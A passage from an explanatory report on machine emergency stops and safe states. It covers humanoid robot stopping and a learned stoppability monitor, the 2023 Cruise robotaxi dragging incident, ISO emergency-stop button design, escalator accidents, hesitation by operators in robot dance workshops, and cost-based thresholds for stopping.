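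Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to this only if the wireless message arrives normally. If the link fails at the wrong moment, the robot stops only after a timer of up to 192 milliseconds runs out, which brings the total closer to 1.3 seconds.

These delays require a lot of floor space. The standard formula for placing a light curtain multiplies the stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, then adds an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the curtain reacts. With a stopping time of 1.1 seconds, the curtain has to be at least 1.76 metres from the robot, and with 1.3 seconds, about 2 metres. That is more than the shorter side of the cell. The formula also assumes that the robot is not walking towards the curtain when a person crosses it.

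To test connection failures, the researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired link and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all twelve trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only twelve trials, the robot's true fall rate could still be as high as about one in five, at 95% confidence. The researchers left the full stopping-distance measurements and the rate of false alarms to later work.

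A humanoid robot that stops in a balanced stance also has to keep its balance. A software crash, a failed sensor or a hard shove can still make it fall, so nobody should treat it like a switched-off machine.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A person may press the stop button at any moment, including when the robot can't stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to recognise those moments. Their G1 humanoid picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and put it down. A separate program stopped the robot by bringing it to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a fixed position.

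The network estimates the probability that the stopping program, started from the robot's current posture and movement, will reach the final stance without a fall, a collision or a joint pushed past its limit. To get training examples, the researchers recorded the robot at work, copied individual moments into a simulator, and ran the stopping program from each one to see how it ended. They took more samples from the stretches where the network had been making mistakes. In simulation, this took roughly 40% fewer examples than even sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

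When the stop was simulated from evenly spaced moments in the real robot's runs, it failed about 35% of the time. In the simulated task, the upper body typically hit something while the legs stood still, and few of the failures seem to have been dramatic falls. The danger was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down its load. The stopping program moved the arms to a fixed position without accounting for the surroundings. For this task, leaving the arms where they were might have avoided many of the collisions, and changing the safe state would be simpler than predicting when it will fail.

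On five new runs of the real robot, the network flagged 94% of the moments from which the stop would fail, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of those from which the stop would succeed. These percentages compare the network's predictions with simulated stops, so they don't show how often the real robot would have stayed upright. In simulations with more floor friction, the network caught 75% of the failures, down from 89%, because the feet gripped and the robot tipped over them.

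The balance between missed failures and false alarms is adjustable. At the most cautious setting in simulation, the network caught 99.4% of failures but classified only 62% of safe moments as safe. Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a safety integrity level on a scale parallel to the performance levels. A classification score from a simulator does not measure how often the whole stop fails dangerously, and the score on the real robot's runs was lower. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, describe its output as a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee.

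The monitor doesn't yet trigger anything, but it is meant to stop the robot before it enters a posture from which stopping would fail. It is still unclear what a button press should do if the robot is already in such a posture. Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery program that would first steer the robot back to a stoppable posture, but this would delay the stop while someone may be in the way. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to restrict the task so that the robot doesn't get into those postures near people.

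### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi collision in San Francisco is the best-documented case of a machine selecting the wrong safe state on a public road. Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines and drew the safety lessons that both had left out of scope.

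At about 9.29 pm, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both pulled away when it turned green. A pedestrian then began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the taxi, and fled.

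| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right, from 31 km/h |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
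| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and find the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault response that ends the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres from its first stop |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun braking as she landed in its lane, though a human driver probably could not have reacted in time. According to Exponent's report for Cruise, an alert driver would have realised that the taxi had hit something and would not have driven on after the first stop without looking.

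The software was meant to keep the car where it had stopped after a severe collision, and to move it to the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a milder one. It judged severity partly by what the car had hit. It treated anything other than a vehicle as a person, so losing track of who was in front of the car did not affect this judgment. It also judged severity by which side of the car had been in contact, and it got this part wrong.

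Just before the impact, the taxi's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even pulling over should not have moved it. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the taxi's position as a place to stop.

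Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout the manoeuvre, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. A fault response meant for a damaged car ended the drive. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

The people who could have helped were slow to fully understand what had happened. Koopman found no evidence that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Emergency workers arrived about eight minutes after the collision and used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise first rated the event as minor and raised the rating to major about two hours after the collision.

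Cruise then also failed in its dealings with regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had relied on a video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out. It also found that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, but it found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and it later cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

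### Stopping in place or moving aside

If a factory robot hits someone and stops, a person has to reset it and give a start command before it can move again. The Cruise taxi released itself from its stop after a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff before moving after a collision, and should not move at all until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short.

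How much that wait helps depends on what the staff can see and how they react. One of Cruise's remote staff reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, which should have been enough to keep the car still. But the remote staff also described the accident as minor. A safer rule would keep the car in place if staff are unsure or don't answer, and would require someone to look under the car before staff release it.

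Moving aside is still a sensible response to many faults, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block a fire engine. Cruise had already been publicly criticised for taxis that got stranded in traffic. Its rules for malfunctions matched the manoeuvre to how well the car could still drive. With a minor fault, the taxi could finish its trip, and with a more serious one, it pulled over. If it partly lost its main driving functions, a backup system steered it away from places such as junctions as it slowed. If it lost them completely, it stopped in its lane. After all but minor faults, the car stayed parked until a field team collected it.

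After a collision, unlike a sensor fault, someone may be against the car or under it. Suppose driving off with someone underneath is certain to injure them seriously, and waiting in a city lane for half a minute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad injury. Pulling over then makes sense only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. On a fast motorway at night, the risk of waiting might be 1 in 100, but the car would still need to be 99% sure that nobody was there. These numbers are invented, but they show why software that has just lost track of a pedestrian should not make this choice on its best guess.

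Cruise's engineers had allowed for the possibility that the car had hit a person, but not that the person might be under the car. If they had allowed for both, the taxi would have stayed still. Some cars would also have stayed stopped in traffic after hitting only a bin, but that seems acceptable on a street with a 40 km/h limit.

The industry's vocabulary can hide this choice. Cruise said the purpose of the pull-over was to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only that the vehicle is stopped and stable and that the risk of a crash is reduced. A car parked at the kerb with someone under its wheels could meet that description. Riders usually ask for a stop when the car has not hit anyone, so whether they should be able to choose between pulling over and stopping in the lane is a separate question.

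### A decision table for a taxi and a humanoid

The table applies these arguments to a driverless taxi and a humanoid robot that carries parts in a cell with a light curtain. The entries are suggestions, and no standard prescribes them in this form.

| Machine and hazard | Safe state | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: has hit a person or something it cannot identify | Standing where it stopped, in park, with hazard lights on | Remote staff, after someone at the scene has checked under and around the car |
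| Taxi: a sensor has failed, with no collision | Parked at the roadside, out of the traffic lanes | A technician, after a repair |
| Taxi: has lost all ability to steer itself | Stopped in its lane, with hazard lights on | A technician, after moving it by hand or by tow truck |
| Taxi: is blocking a railway crossing, with no collision | Stopped at the first safe place beyond the tracks | Remote staff, after finding out why it stopped there |
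| Taxi: smoke in the cabin | Stopped at once where people can step out, with the doors unlocked | Nobody until the fire service has finished, then a technician |
| Humanoid: someone breaks the light curtain | Standing balanced, with the arms still | An operator who has checked that the cell is empty |
| Humanoid: its arm is pinning someone | Balancing on its legs, with the arm yielding to a push | A supervisor, once the person is free and a technician has inspected the robot |
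| Humanoid: has lost its wireless link | Standing balanced | An operator, after the link is back and the cell is clear |
| Humanoid: has fallen over | Lying still with the motor power off | A technician, after an inspection |

The yielding arm is the least certain entry. The robot must relax one limb while balancing with the others, and a person pushing the arm away would disturb that balance. A manufacturer would have to show that this works on the actual robot, or keep people out of its reach.

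Two hazards can also occur together and require opposite responses. If the taxi hits someone on a railway crossing, it should stay still to protect a person trapped underneath, but it should also get off the tracks. The designer has to decide beforehand which takes priority, because the car may have only seconds to act. Staying still protects the person underneath only if the trains can stop in time, so the remote staff need a direct line to the railway's controllers. The doors should also unlock immediately so that anyone aboard can get clear.

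## Placing and marking the control so that people find it and use it

A stop control helps only if someone can find it, recognise it and reach it in time. The main rules on this come from ISO's emergency-stop standard. They suit factories best, because employers there can train the people who work near a machine. Robots on pavements and in homes are also around people who have never seen one before.

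The current edition of the standard dates from 2015. ISO has had it under periodic review since 15 October 2025 but has not yet published a replacement.

### The rules for a factory machine

ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and some of its best-known provisions on emergency stops are only recommendations. The table follows the clauses in *ISO13850*, a guide by the industrial switch maker IDEC.

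| Design choice | ISO's rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the part people press | Red | Requirement |
| Colour behind it | Yellow, if there is a background and as far as practicable | Requirement |
| Text or symbols on either | None | Advice |
| Height of a hand-operated control | 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor or platform | Advice |
| Location | At every operator control station unless the risk assessment shows no need, and wherever else the assessment calls for one | Requirement |
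| Access | Direct and free of hazards, for operators and anyone else who might need the control | Requirement |
| Protective shroud | Only against accidental presses, and only if other measures are not practicable | Advice |
| Release by key | Avoid | Advice |
| Controls on detachable or wireless units | At least one more emergency stop, always available, on the machine itself | Requirement |

Red on yellow works only if designers keep it for emergency stops. The US standard NFPA 79 reserves the combination for them, as a 2015 article in In Compliance Magazine points out. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, recommends black, grey or white for an ordinary stop button and rules out the emergency colours. If the end-of-shift button on a packing line were also red on yellow, someone in a panic might press it and get an ordinary stop, which may leave the motors powered.

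The 2006 edition of the ISO standard, the one before the current edition, made it compulsory for a pressed button to latch mechanically. It also required the button to push its electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, so that opening them would not depend on a spring. If the mechanism broke, sending the stop command took priority over latching. This is the right order, because a button that stops the machine and pops back out is much less dangerous than one that stays in while the machine keeps running.

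ISO discourages buttons that need a key to release them, because someone who slaps the button may injure a hand on a key left in it. The key prevents a colleague from releasing the button while others are still inside the machine, but IDEC suggests using padlocks for this instead. Each worker who goes in hangs a padlock on the pressed button and keeps its key, so nobody can release the button until the last worker has come out.

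### Height, reach and the number of controls

ISO measures the height of a control from the surface people stand on. The recommended range is 0.6 to 1.7 metres above that surface, so for workers on a platform 0.4 metres high, it is 1.0 to 2.1 metres above the floor. A single button suits workers on both the floor and the platform only if it is between 1.0 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

The range fits standing adults. A child or a wheelchair user may reach only the lower part, and someone who has fallen may not reach any of it. A second, lower control is worth having where people could end up on the floor. It could be something other than a button, since the 2006 edition also listed bars, handles, ropes and, for specific applications, foot pedals without a cover.

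Operators spend most of their time at the control panel, but they get hurt in other places too. ISO's examples of other locations for a control include entrances and exits, loading areas, and places where people have to reach into the process. IDEC advises manufacturers to check that a control is also nearby during setup and maintenance, when a technician may be behind the machine.

On a long machine, walking to the stop button can take up most of the available time. If a conveyor is 30 metres long and has a button at each end, a worker in the middle has to walk 15 metres, which takes more than nine seconds at the 1.6 metres per second that designers assume for light curtains. A pull rope along the whole conveyor puts the stop within arm's reach of everyone beside it.

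ISO's 2006 rules required designers of pull ropes to consider how far and how hard someone must pull, how close the rope runs to other objects, and whether people can see it, perhaps with the help of marker flags. If people were likely to pull the rope lengthwise instead of sideways, a pull in either direction had to work. The reset control belonged where the whole rope was in view. Someone also had to inspect the rope's full length before the reset, because the person who pulled it could be caught anywhere along the line.

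Large installations may have several emergency stops that each halt a different section. ISO calls this section the control's span of control, and a person at the control must be able to identify it, preferably from a pictogram or the control's position. If two identical buttons sat side by side, one for the conveyor and one for the robot, a frightened person would have to choose between them. When dividing up a plant, designers have to consider which parts people can see from each position and whether they would notice trouble by sight, sound or smell. A reasonable rule of thumb is that a button should stop all the dangerous equipment visible from it, unless stopping some of that equipment would create a new danger.

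### Accidental presses

A button that trolleys and elbows keep hitting interrupts work, and workers may get into the habit of releasing it without checking why the machine stopped. ISO wants designers to prevent this by placing the control away from busy routes where they can. They can also choose a different type, size or shape of control. A shroud, usually a raised collar around the button, is the last resort, and it must have no sharp edges or rough surfaces.

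According to IDEC, the standard did not permit shrouds before 2015. The 2006 text seems less strict, since it advised only that measures against accidental use should not make the control harder to reach. The current edition allows a collar where a risk assessment supports one.

On a packing line, the emergency stop button can go on a post just behind the trolley lane, where it is in plain view but away from traffic. A delivery robot is always in the middle of a busy route, and shopping bags will bump a large button on its flat lid. A low collar around the button makes sense there, provided that a gloved palm still fits inside it. A hinged cover would keep bags off more reliably, but a person would have to lift it before pressing, and an emergency stop has to work with a single action. A stiffer button would also reduce accidental presses, but a child or someone with weak hands may not be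 able to press it.

### Portable controls that look live

Technicians often program a robot with a teaching pendant, a handheld control unit that has its own emergency stop button. Some pendants are wireless, and others are moved from robot to robot and plugged in. An unplugged pendant on a bench still has a red button, and someone who grabs it in an emergency will lose seconds before realising that the button does nothing.

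The 2006 edition asked only for care to avoid this confusion. The 2015 edition requires a stop on the machine itself and at least one of these measures, which the instructions for the machine must name and explain:

- The button lights up and changes colour when it is active.
- A cover closes over the inactive button by itself. If that is not practicable, a person may put the cover on by hand, but it must stay attached to the unit.
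- Detached or wireless units have a proper storage place.

Storage is the weakest measure because it depends on someone putting the pendant away at the end of a job. The lit button avoids this problem, although a failed lamp could lead people to ignore a button that works.

If one pendant serves several robots, it may also be live but connected to a different robot from the one that is hurting someone. A lit button shows only that the pendant is connected to one of them. ISO requires that people be able to tell which machines a control covers from where they operate it, and displaying the robot's number next to the button might be enough. The fixed button on the robot is still safer because it can't be connected to the wrong machine.

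### Colour alone, or words as well

ISO's advice against text and symbols applies to the button and its yellow background. IDEC explains that machine operators speak many languages and may hesitate at a label they cannot read. The company also expects people to react faster to the colours than to words they can read, but gives no measurements. Arrows that show which way to twist the button must nearly match its colour, because some workers may mistake a conspicuous arrow for the direction in which to operate it.

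This reasoning holds only where people already know the colour code. A factory can teach workers the code on their first day. A pedestrian whose coat is caught in a delivery robot will probably guess that a red button is important, but may not know that it stops the robot or that the public is allowed to press it.

According to an article in In Compliance Magazine, the rule is advice, so manufacturers may still use words, and many fit yellow plates printed with "EMERGENCY STOP". In the EU, they may have to translate the words for each country where they sell the machine.

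ISO has changed its position on symbols. The 2006 edition required every label to carry an abstract symbol from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A 2014 text quoted in the article advised against labels but still prescribed that symbol where one was needed for clarification. The 2015 clause, as IDEC gives it, contains only the advice against text and symbols.

In 2011, ISO registered a separate safety sign to mark the location of emergency stops. It has a white pictogram on a green square, like the signs for emergency exits and eyewash stations, and it goes on the wall near the button. In his article, Geoffrey Peckham says this sign is considerably more intuitive than the IEC symbol. He chairs a US committee on safety signs and runs a company that makes them, and he offers no test results to support his view.

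Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing colour, symbols and words on emergency stops with untrained people. Designers can still satisfy both positions by leaving the button and its background blank, as ISO advises, and putting the words on a separate sign beside them. On a delivery robot, the sign might read "Anyone may press to stop" in the main local languages. "Anyone" is probably the most useful word, because a colour or pictogram can't easily convey permission.

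### Where a mobile robot carries its button

Workers can learn where the override button is on a factory robot that stays in one place, but a mobile robot may approach a stranger from any direction, and the button's position varies by model. Pepper, a humanoid that greets visitors in shops and offices, has it on its back just below the neck, while Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm, has it on its base (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhva, 2026, *Equanimity in HRI*).

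Each position suits only some emergencies. Pepper is about 1.2 metres tall, so its button is at a convenient height, and visitors who play with the robot from the front are unlikely to press it by accident. But they can't see it, and someone whose fingers are stuck in Pepper's arm would have to reach around the robot to find it. A person who has fallen can reach a button on the base, but anyone standing has to bend down to it, possibly under a moving arm. A button there would also probably be lower than ISO's 0.6 metres.

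No published study seems to have examined where people first look when they want to stop an unfamiliar robot. Researchers could run one cheaply by asking people who have never seen the robot to stop it and timing them. Until someone does, the cautious choice is to fit more than one control, so that at least one is visible from every side. The lid of a knee-high delivery robot is below ISO's height range, but many such robots carry a flag on a mast, and a button on the mast would be easier to see and reach.

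A stop button also brings people's hands close to the machine, so it has to be where nothing can trap them. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025), a study of dancers working with robot arms, found that the arms' smooth surfaces gave little indication of where it was safe to hold them. It suggests handles, finger holds and similar features. If a button were next to such a handle, a frightened person could push against the handle as well as press the button, though nobody has tested this combination.

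### Door releases that people can't find

Some cars with electronic door handles have a mechanical release that works but is too well hidden. Pressing a button or pulling a handle in these cars normally sends an electrical signal to the latch. If the car loses power after a crash, the signal fails, and the people inside need the mechanical release. It may have no label and look like trim, or it may be under a mat at the bottom of the door pocket. A back-seat passenger who has never read the manual is unlikely to find it in a smoke-filled cabin.

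NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in September 2025 into the 2021 Tesla Model Y, after owners reported that the outside handles had stopped working. Some were parents who could not get back to a child in the car. In December 2025 the agency began to examine a petition claiming that the 2022 Model 3's mechanical release was hidden, unlabelled and hard to find in an emergency. Unlike the Model Y complaints, the petition concerns a control that works but that people may not find.

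A mandatory Chinese standard published in February 2026 requires new models from January 2027 to have mechanical door releases that work without power, both inside and outside the car. The UN bodies that write vehicle rules have a Special Interest Group on Emergency Door Openings. Its fourth session was scheduled for 3 to 5 February 2026, according to the calendar on GlobalAutoRegs' reference page *UN Regulation No. 5*.

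The US cases are based on complaints, so they don't show how long people search or how many give up. They do illustrate a problem that stop buttons share. The emergency way to open the door is different from the everyday way, so normal use gives people no practice with it. A better door would have a single handle that opens the latch electrically on a light pull and mechanically on a harder one, so nobody would need to remember a second control under stress.

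### Escalator buttons and the people who pass them

The stop buttons on the escalators at Davis station, near Boston, are red, labelled "STOP" and placed at the top and bottom of each escalator, according to a statement from the transit authority in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. Yet no rider pressed one in February 2026 when a man's shirt was strangling him on an escalator there. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency services, some 18 minutes after he fell.

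According to press reports that Perez cites, people passed him on a parallel staircase, and two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Those two tried to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button, may have seen it without connecting it with his shirt, or may have doubted that they were allowed to press it. Better placement would solve only the first of these problems.

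Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. This makes it less likely that people are generally unwilling to help, although a fight in a busy street is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying on the ground before five in the morning.

After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders that they could press the stop button. On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator, and her clothing caught in the machinery. Another rider pressed the button, and she survived with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). Perez says about two minutes passed before the escalator stopped.

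The campaign may have helped, but the two accidents differ in other ways. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person who pressed the button in July was directly ahead of the woman on the escalator. The people in February were on the stairs. News coverage of the February death also reached riders independently of the campaign. Two accidents are also too few to show a trend. If riders pressed the button in half of all such accidents regardless of publicity, there would still be a one-in-four chance that nobody pressed it in the first accident and somebody did in the second.

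Riders in Boston had also used the buttons long before the campaign. When an escalator at Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards and injured nine people, one of the injured credited another rider with finding the emergency stop, according to NECN's *MBTA investigates Back Bay escalator malfunction that injured 9*. NBC Boston reported that somebody also pressed the button at the same station in 2011, when people on their way to a victory parade fell on top of one another. In both cases several people fell at once, which nobody could have mistaken for a man resting or drunk. Whether riders press the button may therefore depend as much on how obvious the emergency is as on how obvious the button is.

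The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator. This is good advice, but few commuters will follow it every morning, so designers should assume that people will start looking for the button only once something has gone wrong.

Making a button easier to find also makes it easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez recounts that the authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

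The fear was reasonable, because an emergency stop on an escalator is abrupt. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a gentler "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres. The public button has to stop the escalator faster than that, so some risk of falls remains. At a typical escalator speed of half a metre per second, steady braking over 1.5 metres takes about six seconds, and the steps would drag a trapped scarf that far before stopping.

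A transit authority can weigh that risk against the benefit. Suppose prominent signs lead to ten more needless presses a year at a station, and one press in 200 injures someone. That adds two injuries in 40 years, probably minor ones. If the signs also help someone press the button in time to save one person from being strangled over the same period, they are worth having. These figures are invented, but an authority could count real presses and falls before deciding to keep its buttons obscure. Fines can deter some of the pranks, and they don't delay a rescue the way obscure buttons do.

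### When the control is already within reach

Pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they know where the controls are and have trained to use them, so poor placement and marking can't explain the low rate. Perez classes this as a failure of decision. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, which give the crew a reason to act when they need it.

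A flight crew may have grounds to expect that they can still correct the approach, and a landing without mishap may encourage them to continue the next time. Their situation is closer to that of an operator who watches a machine drift slightly off its usual path and hopes it will recover than to that of someone with a wheel on their foot, who has no such reason to wait. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often someone near a robot would fail to press a button.

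Benford and colleagues saw this kind of hesitation in five workshops that their team of dancers and researchers held over more than a year. Some of the dancers had disabilities. In the later sessions, one dancer guided a robot arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each dancer had an operator who watched, ready to press an emergency stop button.

In a workshop on 6 February 2024, the robot's arm swung down and touched the back of a dancer crouching beneath it. The operator was visibly distressed and her hand hovered over the stop button, but she did not press it. She said afterwards that she had thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and that she had not been sure her own discomfort was reason enough to shut the robot down. The dancer described the improvisation as one of the nicest moments they had had with the robot, so a stop would have been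 unwelcome on that occasion.

A real fault occurred at the same workshop while the team was testing a recording. A dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off when the team mistakenly replayed on one robot a movement recorded on the other, which had stood in a different space. The dancer drew in their arms, and the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody gave a spoken warning. Nine seconds after the dancer's first reaction, the robot's arm came close to the dancer's thigh and the operator pressed the button. The robot froze with a loud clunk, and the operator said "sorry". She later recalled worrying that she had not pressed the button properly and that she might be spoiling the dancer's fun.

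The team chose these two incidents because they illustrated the themes of its artistic project, so they can't show how common such hesitation is. But the operators were watching closely with a hand at the button, so better placement could not have helped. They hesitated because they were unsure whether the situation justified a stop.

Some of that doubt is easy to remove. Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practise pressing the button beforehand to learn how it feels. A light or tone that confirms the press would also help, since a quieter robot might not stop with an audible clunk. The team could also agree in advance on what calls for a stop, such as any unplanned movement, and make clear that nobody has to apologise for stopping the robot unnecessarily.

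Deciding who should hold the button is harder. The team discussed whether it should be a roboticist or a dancer. A roboticist is more likely to notice that an arm is replaying the wrong recording, while a dancer is better at telling whether a risk is deliberate. Each could hold a button, since either press would stop the robot, but the roboticist would probably interrupt some dances unnecessarily.

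## Setting the risk level at which the machine stops itself or calls a person

The operators in the dance workshops hesitated partly because nobody had agreed how much risk would justify a stop. Software needs a definite threshold, even though people can manage with a vague idea of "too dangerous". The right threshold depends on the drawbacks of stopping and how much harm a stop can prevent.

### Weighing the cost of a stop against the harm

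Suppose a machine that carries on will cause harm L with probability p. Stopping costs c and averts a fraction r of the harm. The expected saving from a stop is p × r × L, and the stop is worthwhile when this exceeds its cost:

p × r × L > c, so stop when p > c / (r × L)

If a needless stop costs $200, a fatal collision counts as a harm of $10 million, and braking averts 80% of that harm, the threshold is 200 / 8,000,000. The car should brake if it estimates at least a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing someone.

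The cost of a needless stop, c, should include injuries as well as lost time. Suppose one hard stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end crash that costs $500,000 in injuries and damage. That adds $500 to the average cost of a stop, which raises c from $200 to $700 and the threshold to about 1 in 11,400. With nobody following, the threshold would drop back to 1 in 40,000.

The cost also depends on what the machine does. Easing off the accelerator might cost $1 in lost time and avert 30% of the harm, so it would be justified once the probability of harm reaches 1 in 3 million. A designer can therefore set several thresholds, so that the car slows slightly at a low probability and brakes hard only at a higher one.

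The value of r falls as the hazard gets closer. Waiting another second may give the software a better estimate of p, but the car can lose most of its chance to stop in that second.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car meets an average of one real hazard per 100,000 km. Its software detects 99% of hazards but raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, it would raise an average of 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

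By the cost rule, the car should still brake every time, because 1% is about 400 times the threshold of 0.000025. The 100 needless stops cost $20,000, while braking for the real hazard prevents about $7.9 million of harm.

A driver who covers 15,000 km a year would get 15 false alarms a year and a real one about every seven years. Many drivers would stop taking the alarm seriously, and some would switch it off, like the lorry drivers in Herrmann's account of automatic braking.

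The company also has a reason to raise the threshold. If doing so cuts false alarms from 100 to 10 per 100,000 km and lowers detection from 99% to 90%, it saves $18,000 in needless stops over that distance but adds $720,000 in expected harm. Passengers notice the smoother ride within days, whereas the system misses an additional hazard only about once every 1.1 million km. The change would be worthwhile only if a needless stop cost more than $8,000.

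A low share of true alarms does not by itself show that the threshold is wrong. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through the example of a factory alert that signals that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Inspecting a container that is already empty wastes 750 shekels, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator agrees with the alert, the chance that the container is empty is 0.99997, so the operator should start cleaning. The paper finds that cleaning is the best choice even if the operator suspects a false alert.

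With errors weighted that way, complying is worthwhile only if at least 87% of alerts are true. For the car, an alarm that is true 1% of the time is good enough, because a missed hazard does so much more harm than a needless stop.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule works only if the machine's risk estimate is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the moments it rates at 1% risk would end in harm. Calibration is hard to check at very low risks because harm is so rare. Among a million moments correctly rated at 1 in 40,000, only about 25 would end in harm.

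Learned systems often produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't calibrated. Sun and colleagues tried six cut-offs, from 0.47 to 0.57, for a network that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely. Across that narrow range, the share of failures the network caught varied from 82% to 99%. They trained the network on data in which half the moments were unsafe, compared with about 30% in the simulated task. Training on balanced data makes the network overestimate the danger, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real failure chance of about 0.3.

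The published results are still enough to choose a cut-off by cost. The table shows which of the six settings gives the lowest expected cost if 30% of moments are unsafe.

| Cost of a missed failure, compared with a needless intervention | Best cut-off | Failures caught | Safe moments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.55 | 89% | 3% |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 94% | 6% |
| 8 times | 0.51 | 96% | 12% |
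| 20 times | 0.49 | 98% | 21% |
| 100 times | 0.47 | 99% | 38% |

The most cautious setting is best only if a missed failure is more than about 41 times as bad as a needless intervention. That is plausible when someone is next to the robot, but doubtful when the robot is alone in its cell and would only knock its arm against a cart. If just 3% of moments were unsafe, the ratio would have to exceed about 570.

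Conformal prediction attaches an error rate to a model's risk scores. Engineers run the model on cases it was not trained on, whose outcomes are known, and find the cut-off that catches, for example, 95% of the failures. They then adjust the cut-off slightly for the sample size. On average, the adjusted cut-off will catch at least 95% of new failures, provided they come from the same conditions.

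A robot can use the same method to decide when to ask for help. If someone tells a kitchen robot to fetch "the bowl", the robot keeps every action that it cannot rule out at the chosen confidence level. It acts if only one action remains, and asks for help if several do, such as fetching the metal bowl and fetching the plastic one.

Sun and colleagues borrowed from this method to decide where to collect more training examples, which does not guarantee an error rate for the finished monitor. A guarantee would also have stopped holding on the floor with more friction, where the monitor missed more failures. An average can also hide a dangerous gap, since a car could catch 95% of hazards overall and still miss most of those that involve small children.

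### Who should act in the time available

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second and, braking at 5 m/s², takes 19.3 metres to stop. Including reaction time, a machine that reacts in 0.5 seconds stops the car in about 26 metres, while a person who reacts in 2.5 seconds stops it in about 54 metres.

If a child steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 50 km/h, the machine stops the car with 14 metres to spare. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react starts braking 5 metres before reaching the child and hits them at about 43 km/h. Calling the driver makes sense only if the hazard is more than 54 metres away, which is nearly four seconds at the car's initial speed. Drivers who have stopped watching the road may take much longer than 2.5 seconds to react.

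When there is time for either to act, the choice depends on how often each gets it wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for this. It uses the probability that something has failed, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost for each of them is:

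P(failure) × miss rate × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

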